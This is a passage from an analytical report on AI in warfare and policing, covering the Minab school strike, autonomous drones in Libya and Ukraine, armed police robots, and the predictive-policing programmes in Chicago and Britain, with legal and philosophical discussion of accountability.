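| Minab prosecutor, cited by Airwars | 156 | 120 students |
| Airwars' own list of names | At least 157 | 123 |

The figure of 182 is probably a mistake. It adds 14 adults to 168 children, but 168 was the earlier official total for all deaths, and the prosecutor counted 26 teachers alone. The early figure of 110 schoolchildren is also doubtful, since the boys and girls in the same announcement add up to 120. One passage on Airwars' page still gives an older minimum of 152, from before Airwars had corroborated more of the names. The best current estimate is slightly over 150 deaths, about 120 of them children.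 Different rules about whom to count could explain small differences between totals. For example, the prosecutor's total includes a six-month-old fetus.

### What is public and what officials have withheld

The evidence that the United States carried out the strike comes from video as well as unnamed officials. Eight munitions experts examined a video for the Washington Post and said it appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. Neither Iran nor Israel has Tomahawks. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an IRGC base, according to Airwars. It has not publicly accepted responsibility, although UN investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime.

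Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Centcom, told Congress that the school sat on an active cruise missile site, according to The Yeshiva World's *CENTCOM Chief*. If there were missiles nearby, parts of the compound could have been lawful targets. But their presence would not make a separate, walled-off school a lawful target or explain why targeting staff had classified the school itself as military.

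The accounts of the 2019 note, the bypassed warnings, the reliance on Maven and the reviewers' confidence all come from anonymous sources. Bloomberg's sources were directly involved in the inquiry, which makes their account more valuable than speculation from former officers. But they may have had reasons to emphasise some failures over others, for example old data or staff cuts rather than the commanders who approved the target. Many news reports repeat the claim that the military relied too much on AI, but several of them rely on the Bloomberg investigation and do not confirm the claim independently.

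The Pentagon's report could settle much of this. An investigator from outside Centcom submitted findings in April, and a US official told CNN that Centcom then needed to examine the failures further because they went back years. In mid-October 2026 the report was still unpublished, and officials intended to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. Truthout's *US Strikes on an Iranian Wedding Killed 5*, written about ten months into the war, still describes investigations of civilian deaths in Iran as delayed.

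Secrecy also makes it harder to prevent further mistakes. CNN's sources said Centcom allowed only a handful of officers to see what investigators had learned from interviews, even though commanders still planning strikes could have used it. They also said that, as of early July, the military had not ordered the usual detailed intelligence review. A US official replied that the inquiry was meant to replace that review.

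### People, data or software

In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans, not AI, were to blame. The base was a fixed site that analysts had probably listed years before. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would have been surprised if it was not already on a target list. Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because a closer comparison of satellite images or an internet search could have revealed the school. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) that month also thought new technology was unlikely to be the cause, though people briefed on the inquiry said it had not yet established who failed to verify the data.

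Palantir denies that its software was at fault and says it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. They added that staff who use such tools often develop expectations that differ from the contract.

Nothing that has come out since March contradicts the claim that people created and kept the false record. But the later account of people relying on Maven makes it harder to treat the software as irrelevant. A program can contribute to a mistake without producing a wrong answer if people check less because they think it is checking for them. Suppose two independent checks each catch half of the outdated entries. A quarter will get past both. If each checker relaxes because of the other and catches only a fifth, 64 per cent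 will get through, compared with 50 per cent for one careful check.

After the strike, Palantir added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target for reasons to disqualify the target. A person familiar with the work said it had already caught some anomalies. The feature should help if it uses sources outside the target database, such as public maps or recent images, but it will probably repeat the same mistake if it only rereads the database entry. The reviewers of the Minab target seem to have lacked a cross-check like the one that exposed the false missile warning of June 1980. They all passed along the same classification, so their agreement was little evidence that it was correct.

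There is no evidence from Gaza or Iran that a machine decided by itself to attack. In Gaza, people approved the use of the list, set the limits on civilian deaths and authorised the strikes. In Iran, Cooper said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". American procedure normally requires approval from an officer of about three-star rank, but it is not known who approved the Minab target. The checks failed in different ways. The Israeli officers said there were so many names that reviewers had almost no time for each one, while the Minab target reportedly went through several reviewers who had no independent reason to doubt the record.

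Attacking more targets makes both problems worse. If one entry in 500 wrongly lists a civilian building as military, a force that attacks 50 targets a year will hit such a building about once in ten years, while one that attacks 1,000 in a day will hit about two that day. To attack 20 times as many targets without making more mistakes, a force would have to cut its list's error rate to one-twentieth, and software that speeds up planning does not do that by itself.

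The hurry at Minab also came from the plan, because commanders wanted to hit everything at once before Iran could respond. The building had stood in the same place for years and, unlike a mobile rocket launcher, could not escape while officers looked again. Delaying the whole operation might have lost the advantage of surprise, but commanders could still have left doubtful buildings off the first day's list. At five minutes a target, a basic search for public signs of civilian use would have taken about 83 hours for 1,000 targets, or one long day for ten analysts.

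## Field evidence: weapons that select targets after launch

People approved the strikes in Gaza and Iran, even if hastily. Some weapons need no such approval after launch, and news reports have announced a "first" for them at least three times since 2021. The evidence ranges from functions that manufacturers advertise to one drone developer's claim.

### Ship guns, air defences and the Harpy

The oldest systems are the best documented. Armed forces openly describe the automatic modes of the guns and missiles that protect ships and bases, including Patriot. Autonomous use is even easier to establish for the Harpy, a radar-seeking weapon in service since the 1990s according to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі штучним інтелектом сам обрав ціль* (2026). IAI designed it to find its own targets, so evidence that someone fired one is close to evidence of an autonomous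 attack.

The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons includes mines, so by that definition autonomous weapons have killed people for as long as armies have laid mines. People who make claims about the first autonomous killing must therefore mean something narrower, usually a drone that recognises targets with a camera. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), similarly treats air defences and heat-seeking missiles as less than truly autonomous, even when nobody supervises them.

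### The Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known claim comes from the *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), by the UN investigators monitoring the country's arms embargo. The report describes how government forces drove back those of the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020. It says that combat drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down his convoys and retreating fighters, and that the autonomous systems were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the ...".

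The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish attack drone that can operate autonomously or manually, according to KPBS (2021). The Panel described how the weapons had been set up, but not what any of them did on a particular flight. Its use of "or" also leaves unclear which kind of drone made the attacks. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* points out that the Panel didn't establish whether a Kargu-2 had killed anyone or which mode it was in.

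Some readers inferred deaths from the next paragraph of the Panel's report, which mentions "significant casualties". The ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* takes the phrase to mean casualties among Haftar's forces, but in the Panel's text it follows a sentence about Haftar's Pantsir air-defence systems and refers to losses of those systems.

The Panel was trying to find out who had broken the embargo, so the drone's operating mode hardly mattered to its work. It listed the Kargu-2 as a transfer by Turkey, which gave the Panel little or no information about supplies. The same list includes a Harpy, whose autonomy is much better documented. UNIDIR concludes that it is impossible to say whether the Kargu-2 attack involved an autonomous weapon. The drones would meet most definitions if they could tell many kinds of target apart and carry out every step of a strike, but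 they were closer to heat-seeking missiles if they merely locked on to objects and tracked them.

### Why jamming moves guidance on board

A pilot steers a radio-controlled attack drone by watching its video and sending it commands. A jammer can break both links with radio noise. Armies put jammers around the things they most want to protect, so the signal is likely to fail shortly before impact, when steering matters most. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex described a 20-kilometre strike on what appeared to be a Russian tank. He said that without the AI guidance, "we simply could not hit it".

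A computer on the drone can complete the attack without either link. It can also replace satellite navigation, which armies jam too. Euromaidan Press (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry describes drones that find their position by comparing roads, rivers and terrain with stored satellite images. According to Trench Art, AI targeting spread on a large scale to short-range Ukrainian drones in 2025 and to mid-range ones in 2026.

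Jamming is one reason for the change. Others are that steep dives can break a drone's satellite link and that drone pilots have become prime targets. Ukraine, whose army is smaller than Russia's, also hopes that one person will eventually be able to control many drones.

### Locking on and searching

With most of this guidance, a person marks a vehicle in the drone's video, and the software then follows that vehicle and steers towards it, even if the drone loses its link to the operator. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* calls this "target lock". Target lock doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon in the ICRC's sense, because a person chooses the target.

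The people who launch a searching drone give it an area and a type of target instead of a specific target, so they don't know which vehicle it will hit. The Harpy searches for radars this way, but a drone using a camera to look for trucks will find many more civilian vehicles that match.

Some functions fall between human and autonomous target selection. Software with automatic reacquisition can find a target again after losing it. If the target is a truck and a similar one has driven into view, the drone might follow the wrong truck, even though a person chose the original. In June 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones close to Russian airbases in lorries and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said that drones that lost their signal followed a planned route and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. People chose the airbases, but that account doesn't establish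 whether they also chose each aircraft. Firstpost's *In a first, Ukraine's 3 AI drones decide when and how* reports that in another Ukrainian attack, three drones determined among themselves when to strike a Russian position. Drones can do this without choosing the target.

### How many, and how accurate

In early 2025, Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate of about 10,000 AI-guided Ukrainian drones, about 0.5 per cent of the total. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), thought Ukraine wanted AI guidance on at least half of the drones it bought that year, or about a million.

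By September 2026 the numbers were much larger. A defence source told Janes (2026) that in three months Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornets, a single type of attack drone, against targets inside Russia, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes' reference work says the Hornet detects targets autonomously as well as tracking them, while UNIAN, citing Business Insider, says it uses target lock. The count therefore shows how common on-board guidance has become, but not how many Hornets selected their own targets.

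CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that strikes are three to four times as likely to succeed with autonomous navigation. Breaking Defense gives the same figure, but it was reporting Bondar's CSIS work, so this isn't independent confirmation. Breaking Defense also predicted "easily a twelve-fold increase in killing power". If half of a fleet hits three or four times as often and the number of drones stays the same, total hits would be only 2 to 2.5 times as high.

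CSIS also reports that software can now recognise targets from an average of 1 kilometre away in combat, up from 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 300 metres in about 11 seconds and a kilometre in 36. A pilot can therefore hand control to the software earlier, perhaps before the drone reaches the jammed area.

These success rates are hard to check. In 2024 a Ukrainian software maker told The Christian Science Monitor that jamming around valuable targets sometimes made it impossible to confirm strikes visually. The company had delivered more than 10,000 copies of its targeting software, but could confirm only that the software had destroyed three tanks and many logistics targets. A hit rate also doesn't show whether the drone hit the right target. If a searching drone strikes a civilian lorry and nobody sees the result, its owners may count the strike as a success.

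### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya, a small drone that looks like a model aeroplane, exploded near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) cites Ukrainian officials and drone experts who said that people had sent the drone to the station but it selected its exact target there by itself, most likely propane tanks.

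The evidence is much more detailed than in Libya. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) lists the main findings. The drones had cameras but no antennas, and none of the half-dozen or so in the group was transmitting radio signals. Inside such drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. The computer in the drone that struck the city wasn't encrypted, so investigators could see stored images of the terrain and code indicating which types of object the drone had learned to recognise and attack.

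No single clue proves that a drone chose its target. A drone without an antenna can't be piloted by radio, but it could receive commands through a fibre-optic cable or fly to fixed coordinates. Terrain images show only how it navigated. Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to the ground in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* points out. The code matters most because it concerns targets, and together with the missing antennas it is good evidence that the drone chose its own.

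That case still depends on Ukrainian experts' description of the code. Meduza notes that The New York Times showed the wreckage of two other drones, not the one that killed the three people. Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the newspaper's photographs were its products, but that can't establish what they were doing. Other reports, including Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*, relayed the same investigation. Even so, this is the best-supported public case of a camera-guided drone choosing a target in an attack that killed people.

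People had already picked the petrol station, so the drone's software chose only between objects there. A government could try to argue, by analogy with the UN chair's example of an enemy formation picked out in advance, that people had therefore chosen the target. The drone never reached its target. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. The immediate cause of the deaths was therefore a navigation failure.

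Defenders in Zaporizhzhia have put up plastic sheets at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the recognition software. They have also put up about 240 miles of netting against drones.

### Tests and weaker claims

Mykhailo Fedorov, until recently Ukraine's defence minister, told The New York Times that his country had tested its own fully autonomous system in Russian-occupied Crimea. Tom's Hardware reports that the targets were fuel storage and military equipment. Fedorov's admission is good evidence that the tests took place, especially because Ukraine officially says it doesn't field such weapons. No deaths from the tests had been reported by late August 2026.

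There is much less evidence for an earlier test near Chasiv Yar, in eastern Ukraine. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes ten drones that cut their own communications around mid-2024, searched for Russian soldiers and killed some. The claim comes from one Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, and Ukraine has not confirmed it. Tom's Hardware nevertheless reports the killings as fact. Small Wars Journal also reports that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception, which seems to conflict with the defence ministry's description of drones that switch to autonomous control for their final approach.

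Claims about other wars are weaker still. Both sides in Sudan use drones, but nobody seems to have published wreckage or code showing that one chose its own target. Reporting on Israel's Server in the Sky describes it as passing information to people. Small Wars Journal writes that American forces in the Iran war left the final decision to a person.

The technology works under test conditions. InternetUA describes a January 2026 demonstration on a Swedish range in which a small drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. A pilot stood by but didn't intervene. A snow-covered test range with a few prepared targets is much easier to search than a road full of traffic.

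### Whether a person should make the final choice

Some Ukrainian makers leave the choice of target to the operator. The Fourth Law's TFL-1 guidance module starts tracking a target only after the operator has selected it, as Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* explains. The practical reason is the fear of hitting the wrong target. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that an error during a 200-kilometre flight could make a drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians. He expects operators to keep guiding drones to the target area for some time, even if the drones then search by themselves. The military analyst Oleksii Hetman adds that the software compares camera images with stored examples and doesn't understand a situation as an operator would.

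The opposing argument is that manual control fails too. Suppose an army wants to destroy 20 trucks, and jamming leaves its pilots with a 20 per cent hit rate. They will need about 100 drones, and 80 will miss. If on-board guidance raises the hit rate to 70 per cent, they will need about 29, and nine will miss. Where people live near the target, those 71 fewer misses could save lives. Kramer reports that some experts go further and want to require AI in future weapons, because ordinary bombs and shells cannot check what is below them.

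This argument is strong for target lock, because the person still chooses the truck and the software makes the drone more likely to hit it. It is much weaker for drones that search for their own targets. They may also miss less often, but they can hit the wrong truck, and the published success rates don't measure how often that happens. A fair comparison would count wrong targets as well as misses, in places with civilian traffic.

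### Why outsiders can rarely tell

A drone that attacks a target chosen by a person can have the same camera, computer and motors as one that selects its own, because the difference may be a software setting. When Ukrainian intelligence found an Nvidia computer in a Russian Shahed drone, United24 Media reported only that it was "believed to enable" target recognition. The computer is evidence of what the drone might be able to do, but it doesn't establish whether the drone selected its own target on its last flight.

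Witnesses can't help much in identifying drones that choose their own targets, because these look like any other drone from the ground. Radio silence at impact doesn't prove that a drone chose its own target, since one that an operator has locked onto a target also finishes its attack alone after losing its signal. UNIDIR adds that manufacturers exaggerate their products' intelligence, that governments may falsely claim to have kept a person in control, and that even taking a weapon apart won't always reveal what it can do. Any treaty that depends on distinguishing these weapons from others will face the same problem.

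Small Wars Journal points out that a weapon operating without a link may leave no operator's log or video. The best remaining records may be the mission plan and software settings, and the army that launched the drone has little reason to publish them. Investigators learned more in Zaporizhzhia because the drones had no antennas, some failed to explode and the computer wasn't encrypted, but Russia could encrypt the computers in later drones.

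## Policing: armed robots and predictions of violence

So far, when police have used robots to deliver force, a person has chosen the target. In July 2016, Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers in Dallas, Texas, and barricaded himself in a college building. When negotiations failed, officers attached about a pound of plastic explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and set off the charge, killing him. News reports described it as the first time American police had killed someone with a robot.

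The robot did not use artificial intelligence, but it affected the choices open to the police. Police may kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The police chief, David Brown, said that any other option would have put officers in grave danger, and a grand jury later declined to charge anyone. Waiting was also risky, because Johnson was armed, had said he wanted to kill more officers and claimed to have planted bombs. But officers can often wait longer when only a machine has to approach a suspect. If a gunman is alone in a sealed room with nobody in range, the officers' safety is a reason to send in a robot, but not a reason for it to carry explosives rather than a camera or a telephone.

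### Lethal robots and Taser drones

Dallas police improvised their weapon during the standoff. California cities have to consider such uses in advance, because a 2021 law requires police to get their elected local government's approval for a written policy on military-style equipment, including remote-controlled robots. In November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8–3 for a policy that let police kill with robots when lives were in imminent danger and other methods had failed or would not work. Only a few senior officers could authorise it. The police said they had no plans to fit guns to robots but might use explosives. After a week of protests, the board reversed itself, barred robots from using deadly force and sent the issue back to a committee.

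In 2022 Axon, the company that makes Tasers, asked its ethics board about a small trial of police drones armed with Tasers, and the board voted 8–4 against it. A few weeks later, after a gunman murdered 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings. Nine of the board's 12 members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

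Smith had an obvious argument, since police at Uvalde had waited more than an hour to confront the gunman, and a drone could do so without risking an officer's life. The members who resigned objected to the constant camera surveillance the plan would require, and thought the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings. Police might also be tempted to use a weapon meant for rare massacres in ordinary arrests, where they would otherwise often keep talking rather than use a gun.

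In 2025, Florida set aside more than half a million dollars for a school trial of drones from Campus Guardian Angel, a Texas company. The drones would be kept inside the school, and remote pilots would use them to distract a gunman with sirens and lights, spray him with a pepper irritant or ram him. The company says its drones can reach an attacker within seconds, but it bases this on demonstrations. In China, a manufacturer has promoted a ball-shaped police robot that can carry a net launcher and tear gas, and police in Wenzhou have taken it on patrol.

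The best evidence that distance protects officers comes from unarmed robots. In March 2024, Massachusetts police sent a robot dog into a house where a man had barricaded himself, and he shot the robot instead of an officer. That supports using robots to look and talk first, but it doesn't show that arming them would reduce shootings further. One death in Dallas is far too little evidence to tell whether it would. Armed robots could reduce shootings by giving frightened officers more time, or they could increase the use of force by making it easier and safer for the police.

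### How Chicago scored people

Software that predicts violence can also lead police to use force against people. From 2012, the Chicago Police Department used a series of models to estimate who was likely to be involved in a shooting. Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology developed the first version of the Strategic Subject List (SSL), which predicted who would be murdered rather than who would commit murder.

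*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016), an evaluation by RAND Corporation researchers, explains how the program worked. Suppose police arrest Adam and Ben together, and someone later murders Ben. Adam then has a first-degree link to a murder victim. If police had instead arrested Adam with Carl, and Carl with Ben on another occasion, Adam would have a second-degree link. The program counted both kinds of link over the previous five years and gave recent ones more weight. Each extra link raised the score by more than the one before. For some people with many links, the estimated risk was thousands of times that of the general public. This was probably an artefact of the formula, so the researchers capped the score at "500+".

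A man could get a high score because police had once arrested him for a minor offence alongside people whose friends were later killed. The score did not use convictions or measure whether someone had been violent.

Each police district was meant to receive the names of its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone at the cap. A central police office then altered the selection using its own intelligence, and in March 2013 the department issued a list of 426 people. It gave commanders almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In most districts, officers made more contact with the people listed, visiting them at home or stopping them when they happened to see them. In one district, a commander and someone from a non-profit organisation visited people to warn them that they were in danger.

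### What the RAND evaluation found

The ideal test would have put some high-risk people on the list at random and left others off, but the police department refused. It had already left off many people with similar scores, however, so Saunders and colleagues compared listed people with unlisted ones. They started with 17,754 people who had at least one link to a murder victim and gave the most weight to those who most resembled the listed people in age, arrest history and other respects. After weighting, the comparison group had an effective sample size of about 273 people. The listed people still had higher risk scores, so the researchers also adjusted for that difference.

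They found no significant difference in the chance of being shot or murdered over the following year. Murders across the city fell by about four a month after the list came out, but the researchers found similar falls when they repeated the analysis with earlier start dates for the list. Murders were therefore already falling, and there was no sign that the list had made them fall faster.

The people on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the matched comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, but this estimate is based on the arrests of only nine people from the list and five from the comparison group. People on the list were also about 50 per cent more likely to have at least one recorded police stop or contact, though not significantly more likely to be arrested overall.

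There are at least three possible explanations for the extra shooting arrests. The list might have provoked people into violence, but Saunders and colleagues found no other evidence of this. It might have helped detectives catch people who really had fired a gun, or it might have drawn suspicion to people who hadn't. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked at people on this list of likely victims as possible suspects, which fits either of the last two explanations. The researchers counted arrests rather than convictions, so their results don't show which explanation is right.

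The evaluation is a weak test of whether predictions can help anyone, because the police did little with them. In more than two-thirds of the management presentations that researchers observed, nobody mentioned the list. But the evaluation is fairly good evidence that giving officers a list of names without a plan won't protect the people on it.

Only three of the 426 people were among the city's 405 murder victims that year. Their murder rate of 0.7 per cent was 233 times the rate for residents without a criminal record, roughly 50 times the rate for Chicago as a whole, and only about twice the rate for other people with links to murder victims. An officer who hears only the 233 figure will probably treat one of these people very differently than an officer who also hears that the same person had a 99.3 per cent chance of surviving the year.

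### When an arrest becomes evidence

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) describes how the program grew. By July 2018, 399,412 people had a score, because the model now covered everyone arrested in the four years before each calculation. People could have a score after an arrest for a non-violent misdemeanour, but shooting victims who had never been arrested had none.

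Later versions predicted who would become a victim or an offender. They used a person's age at latest arrest, whether the person had been shot or assaulted, arrests for violence and weapons offences, and, in the fifth version, drug arrests and gang membership. They counted an arrest as a crime even if prosecutors had dropped the charges or a court had acquitted the person.

Using arrests in this way can make a prediction confirm itself. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people behave identically, and 100 people in each group commit an offence each year. Police have flagged the first group and watch it more closely, so they catch 30 of its offenders and 20 of the other group's. A model trained on those arrests will rate the first group as 50 per cent more dangerous. If police then divide their attention 60 to 40 to match, they will again make 30 arrests in the first group and 20 in the other. Each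 year's arrests will therefore seem to confirm the model, even though both groups offend at the same rate.

The gap grows if police respond more than proportionately. If they square the ratio each time, arrests in the first group go from 1.5 times those in the second to 2.25 times, and then about five times. More data won't correct the error, because the same policing produces the data. Police could check for this error with information that depends less on where they look, such as surveys of crime victims or hospital records of gunshot wounds.

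Some of the conditions for such a loop existed in Chicago. People on the first list had more contact with police and more arrests for shootings, and later versions used arrests for violence as an input. In 2015, officers began mentioning scores in arrest reports, and prosecutors sometimes received them. Under police rules, people who received an official warning because of their score could face harsher charges if arrested again. But the RAND evaluation followed people for only a year, so it can't show how much the loop raised anyone's score.

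The department did not update the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. One district commander guessed that about 95 per cent of the people with scores were gang members or associates, but police records identified only 16 per cent as gang members. The Chicago Office of Inspector General also found that nobody had evaluated versions two to five. When RAND published its criticism of the first version, the department replied that it was already using the fifth. The department ended the program on 1 November 2019.

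### Britain's homicide-prediction project

In April 2025, Statewatch, a British civil liberties charity, disclosed that the Ministry of Justice was working on a "Homicide Prediction Project". Its documents showed that Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on between 100,000 and 500,000 people, including victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected information about mental health, addiction, self-harm and disability to have "significant predictive power", and the documents referred to the system's "future operationalisation". The ministry said the project was only research. According to Desmarais (2025), it described the aim as a review of "offender characteristics that increase the risk of committing homicide".

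The ministry published the results in December 2025 under a milder title, *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025). The study used records from before 2015 on 274,811 people in England and Wales who already had at least one conviction. By the start of 2024, courts had convicted 4.2 per cent of them of homicide or other serious violence. The model therefore "predicted" events that had already happened, and it did not cover people with no criminal record.

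The broader target and long follow-up made the task easier. England and Wales have about 600 homicides a year. Suppose a very good test could identify 90 per cent of the people who will kill someone next year, while wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of everyone else. Among 48 million adults, it would correctly flag 540 killers and wrongly flag about 480,000 other people. Only about one in 890 flagged people would kill someone. The same base-rate problem puts many civilians on a targeting list, but it is much worse here because murder is so rare.

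Serious violence over nine years among people with convictions is much more common, yet most of the model's positive predictions were still wrong. About one in five of the men it flagged later had such a conviction. The report's figures for its training data imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 men:

| | Later conviction for serious violence | No such conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 7 | 30 |
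| Not flagged | 38 | 925 |

The model classified 932 men correctly, or 93 per cent, but a program that flagged nobody would have been right about 955. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for predictions of rare crimes, since a program that identifies no dangerous people can score higher than one that identifies some. The model did much better than chance at picking out men at higher risk, but it missed more than four-fifths of those who went on to commit serious violence.

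Results for women were less certain. According to the report's text, about one in 15 flagged women was later convicted of serious violence, but the report's figure for data not used to build the model is 4.5 per cent, or one in 22.

Some of the false positives may not have been mistakes. Probation officers were already supervising the riskiest people and may have prevented some of the violence. Other people counted as false positives may have committed crimes that police never solved. But there is no way to tell from the figures who these people were, and a person under supervision can't prove that he would have stayed peaceful without it.

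The study also weakens the case for collecting so much sensitive data. Local police records did not significantly improve the ministry's predictions, although the records covered less than a tenth of the people studied. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men, while psychological problems, including depression, ranked eighth for women. Criminal history, age and violence in prison were much more useful. Men under 25 who had assaulted prison staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

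Statewatch argues that such systems reproduce racism in the justice system, and cites earlier ministry research that found the ministry's existing models less accurate for Black offenders. Setchi and colleagues report similar false-positive rates across ethnic groups, but only after controlling for differences in conviction rates and other characteristics. If biased policing caused some of those differences, controlling for them would hide part of the bias. Using convictions is still an improvement on Chicago's use of arrests, because a court has at least examined the evidence.

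The project has not become an operational tool. Its report recommends using some of its methods and variables in the ministry's next generation of risk assessments, and encourages police forces to develop their own predictors with legal and ethical safeguards. "Research only" is therefore accurate about the model, but the work could still have practical effects. The ministry already uses an older system, OASys, to assess more than 1,300 people a day, according to Statewatch, and planned to replace it in 2026. Staff use OASys scores alongside their own judgement in sentence plans and supervision.

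British police also want to predict violence. Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI* reports that in January 2026 Andy Marsh, the head of the College of Policing, said predictive tools could help identify the 1,000 men who pose the greatest danger to women and girls. He wanted to "take the battle to those individuals". The same month, the government announced a national centre to test police AI and a public-sector registry of the tools forces use, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office announces sweeping police technology plans*.

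### Whether a list can help

A list with many false positives can still be useful if it benefits the people on it. Chicago used its scores partly to refer people to social services, and the county sheriff used them for a voluntary programme of anger management and conflict resolution for people in custody. If a social worker visits 426 people, three of whom would otherwise be murdered, the other 423 visits do little harm, but if armed officers visit instead, the harm to those 423 people may easily outweigh any benefit.

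Saunders and colleagues cite a review of programmes that combined warnings, enforcement and offers of help for small groups of active offenders. The review found promising reductions in community violence, but police and local people had chosen the groups without a predictive model, so it supports the intervention more than the software. To justify the software, a trial would have to show that the software finds people who benefit from help and whom outreach workers would have missed.

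The developers of Chicago's list later reported that 29 per cent of the 400 highest-scoring people in an improved version became involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a much better basis for offering help, but the figure combines victims with offenders, who may need different things, and the other 71 per cent had no such involvement.

Such a score cannot justify shooting someone, because a nine-year forecast contains no information about what the person is doing now. In practice, an officer who has seen a high score may read an ambiguous movement as a threat. Neither the Chicago evaluation nor the British study measured whether scores affect decisions to shoot.

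### Laws on prediction and armed robots

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned the sale or use of AI systems to assess the risk that a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. The Act's introductory text gives nationality, place of residence, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The ban doesn't cover software that helps people assess someone's involvement in a crime when verifiable facts already link that person to it.

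The word "solely" limits the ban, so police can still use a risk score alongside other evidence, although the Act classes such systems as high-risk and will require controls on their data, record-keeping and human oversight. A department might therefore try to avoid the ban by having an officer approve each score, even if the approval was as hasty as the reviews that Israeli officers described for Lavender.

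Chicago's first list would also be hard to classify under the ban, because it predicted who would be murdered and the ban concerns the risk of offending. Police nevertheless used the list to find suspects. The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The ban also doesn't cover the Ministry of Justice's work, because Britain is outside the EU.

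The United States has no comparable national ban on crime prediction, but some cities have their own rules. In 2020, Santa Cruz, California, prohibited predictive policing unless the city council specifically approves it.

American rules on armed robots are also patchy. North Dakota bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less-lethal ones such as Tasers, while Virginia and Maine prohibit police from using weaponised drones. Federal aviation law forbids flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the aviation regulator authorises it. These rules apply only to aircraft, so none would have stopped the robot in Dallas, which drove along the floor. California's approval law also covers ground robots, but it lets each city allow lethal force, as San Francisco briefly did.

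## Legal analysis: who answers for an unlawful strike

When Dallas police killed a gunman with a robot, it was clear who had used force, so a grand jury could decide whether to charge the officers. Responsibility for a strike is harder to assign when a company built the software that recommended the target, an analyst supplied the data, a reviewer accepted the recommendation and a general set the pace of strikes. Some philosophers think nobody can fairly be blamed if the weapon also picks its own target after launch.

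### Sparrow's responsibility gap

The philosopher Robert Sparrow made the best-known version of this argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines a weapon that makes its own decisions, which even its makers can't predict, and that bombs soldiers who have surrendered. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An army can fight justly only if somebody is responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
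2. The programmer isn't responsible, having warned the buyer of the weapon's limits and had no way to predict this decision.
3. The commander isn't responsible, because the weapon chose the target and the commander couldn't control that choice.
4. The machine isn't responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that can't suffer.
5. Nobody is therefore responsible, so armies should not use such weapons.

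The claim about the commander is the weakest. We blame a soldier who lays mines on the path to a school, even though he doesn't choose which child steps on one, because he chose to leave a weapon there that he couldn't control. Critics of Sparrow likewise say that deploying an unpredictable autonomous weapon is a choice, and a reckless one if civilians are nearby. Sparrow had considered this reply. He accepted that officers answer for the risk of a stray shell, though he thought this became less fair as weapons made more of their own decisions. But a commander has more reason not to launch a weapon if he can't predict what it will attack, so he is more to blame if he does.

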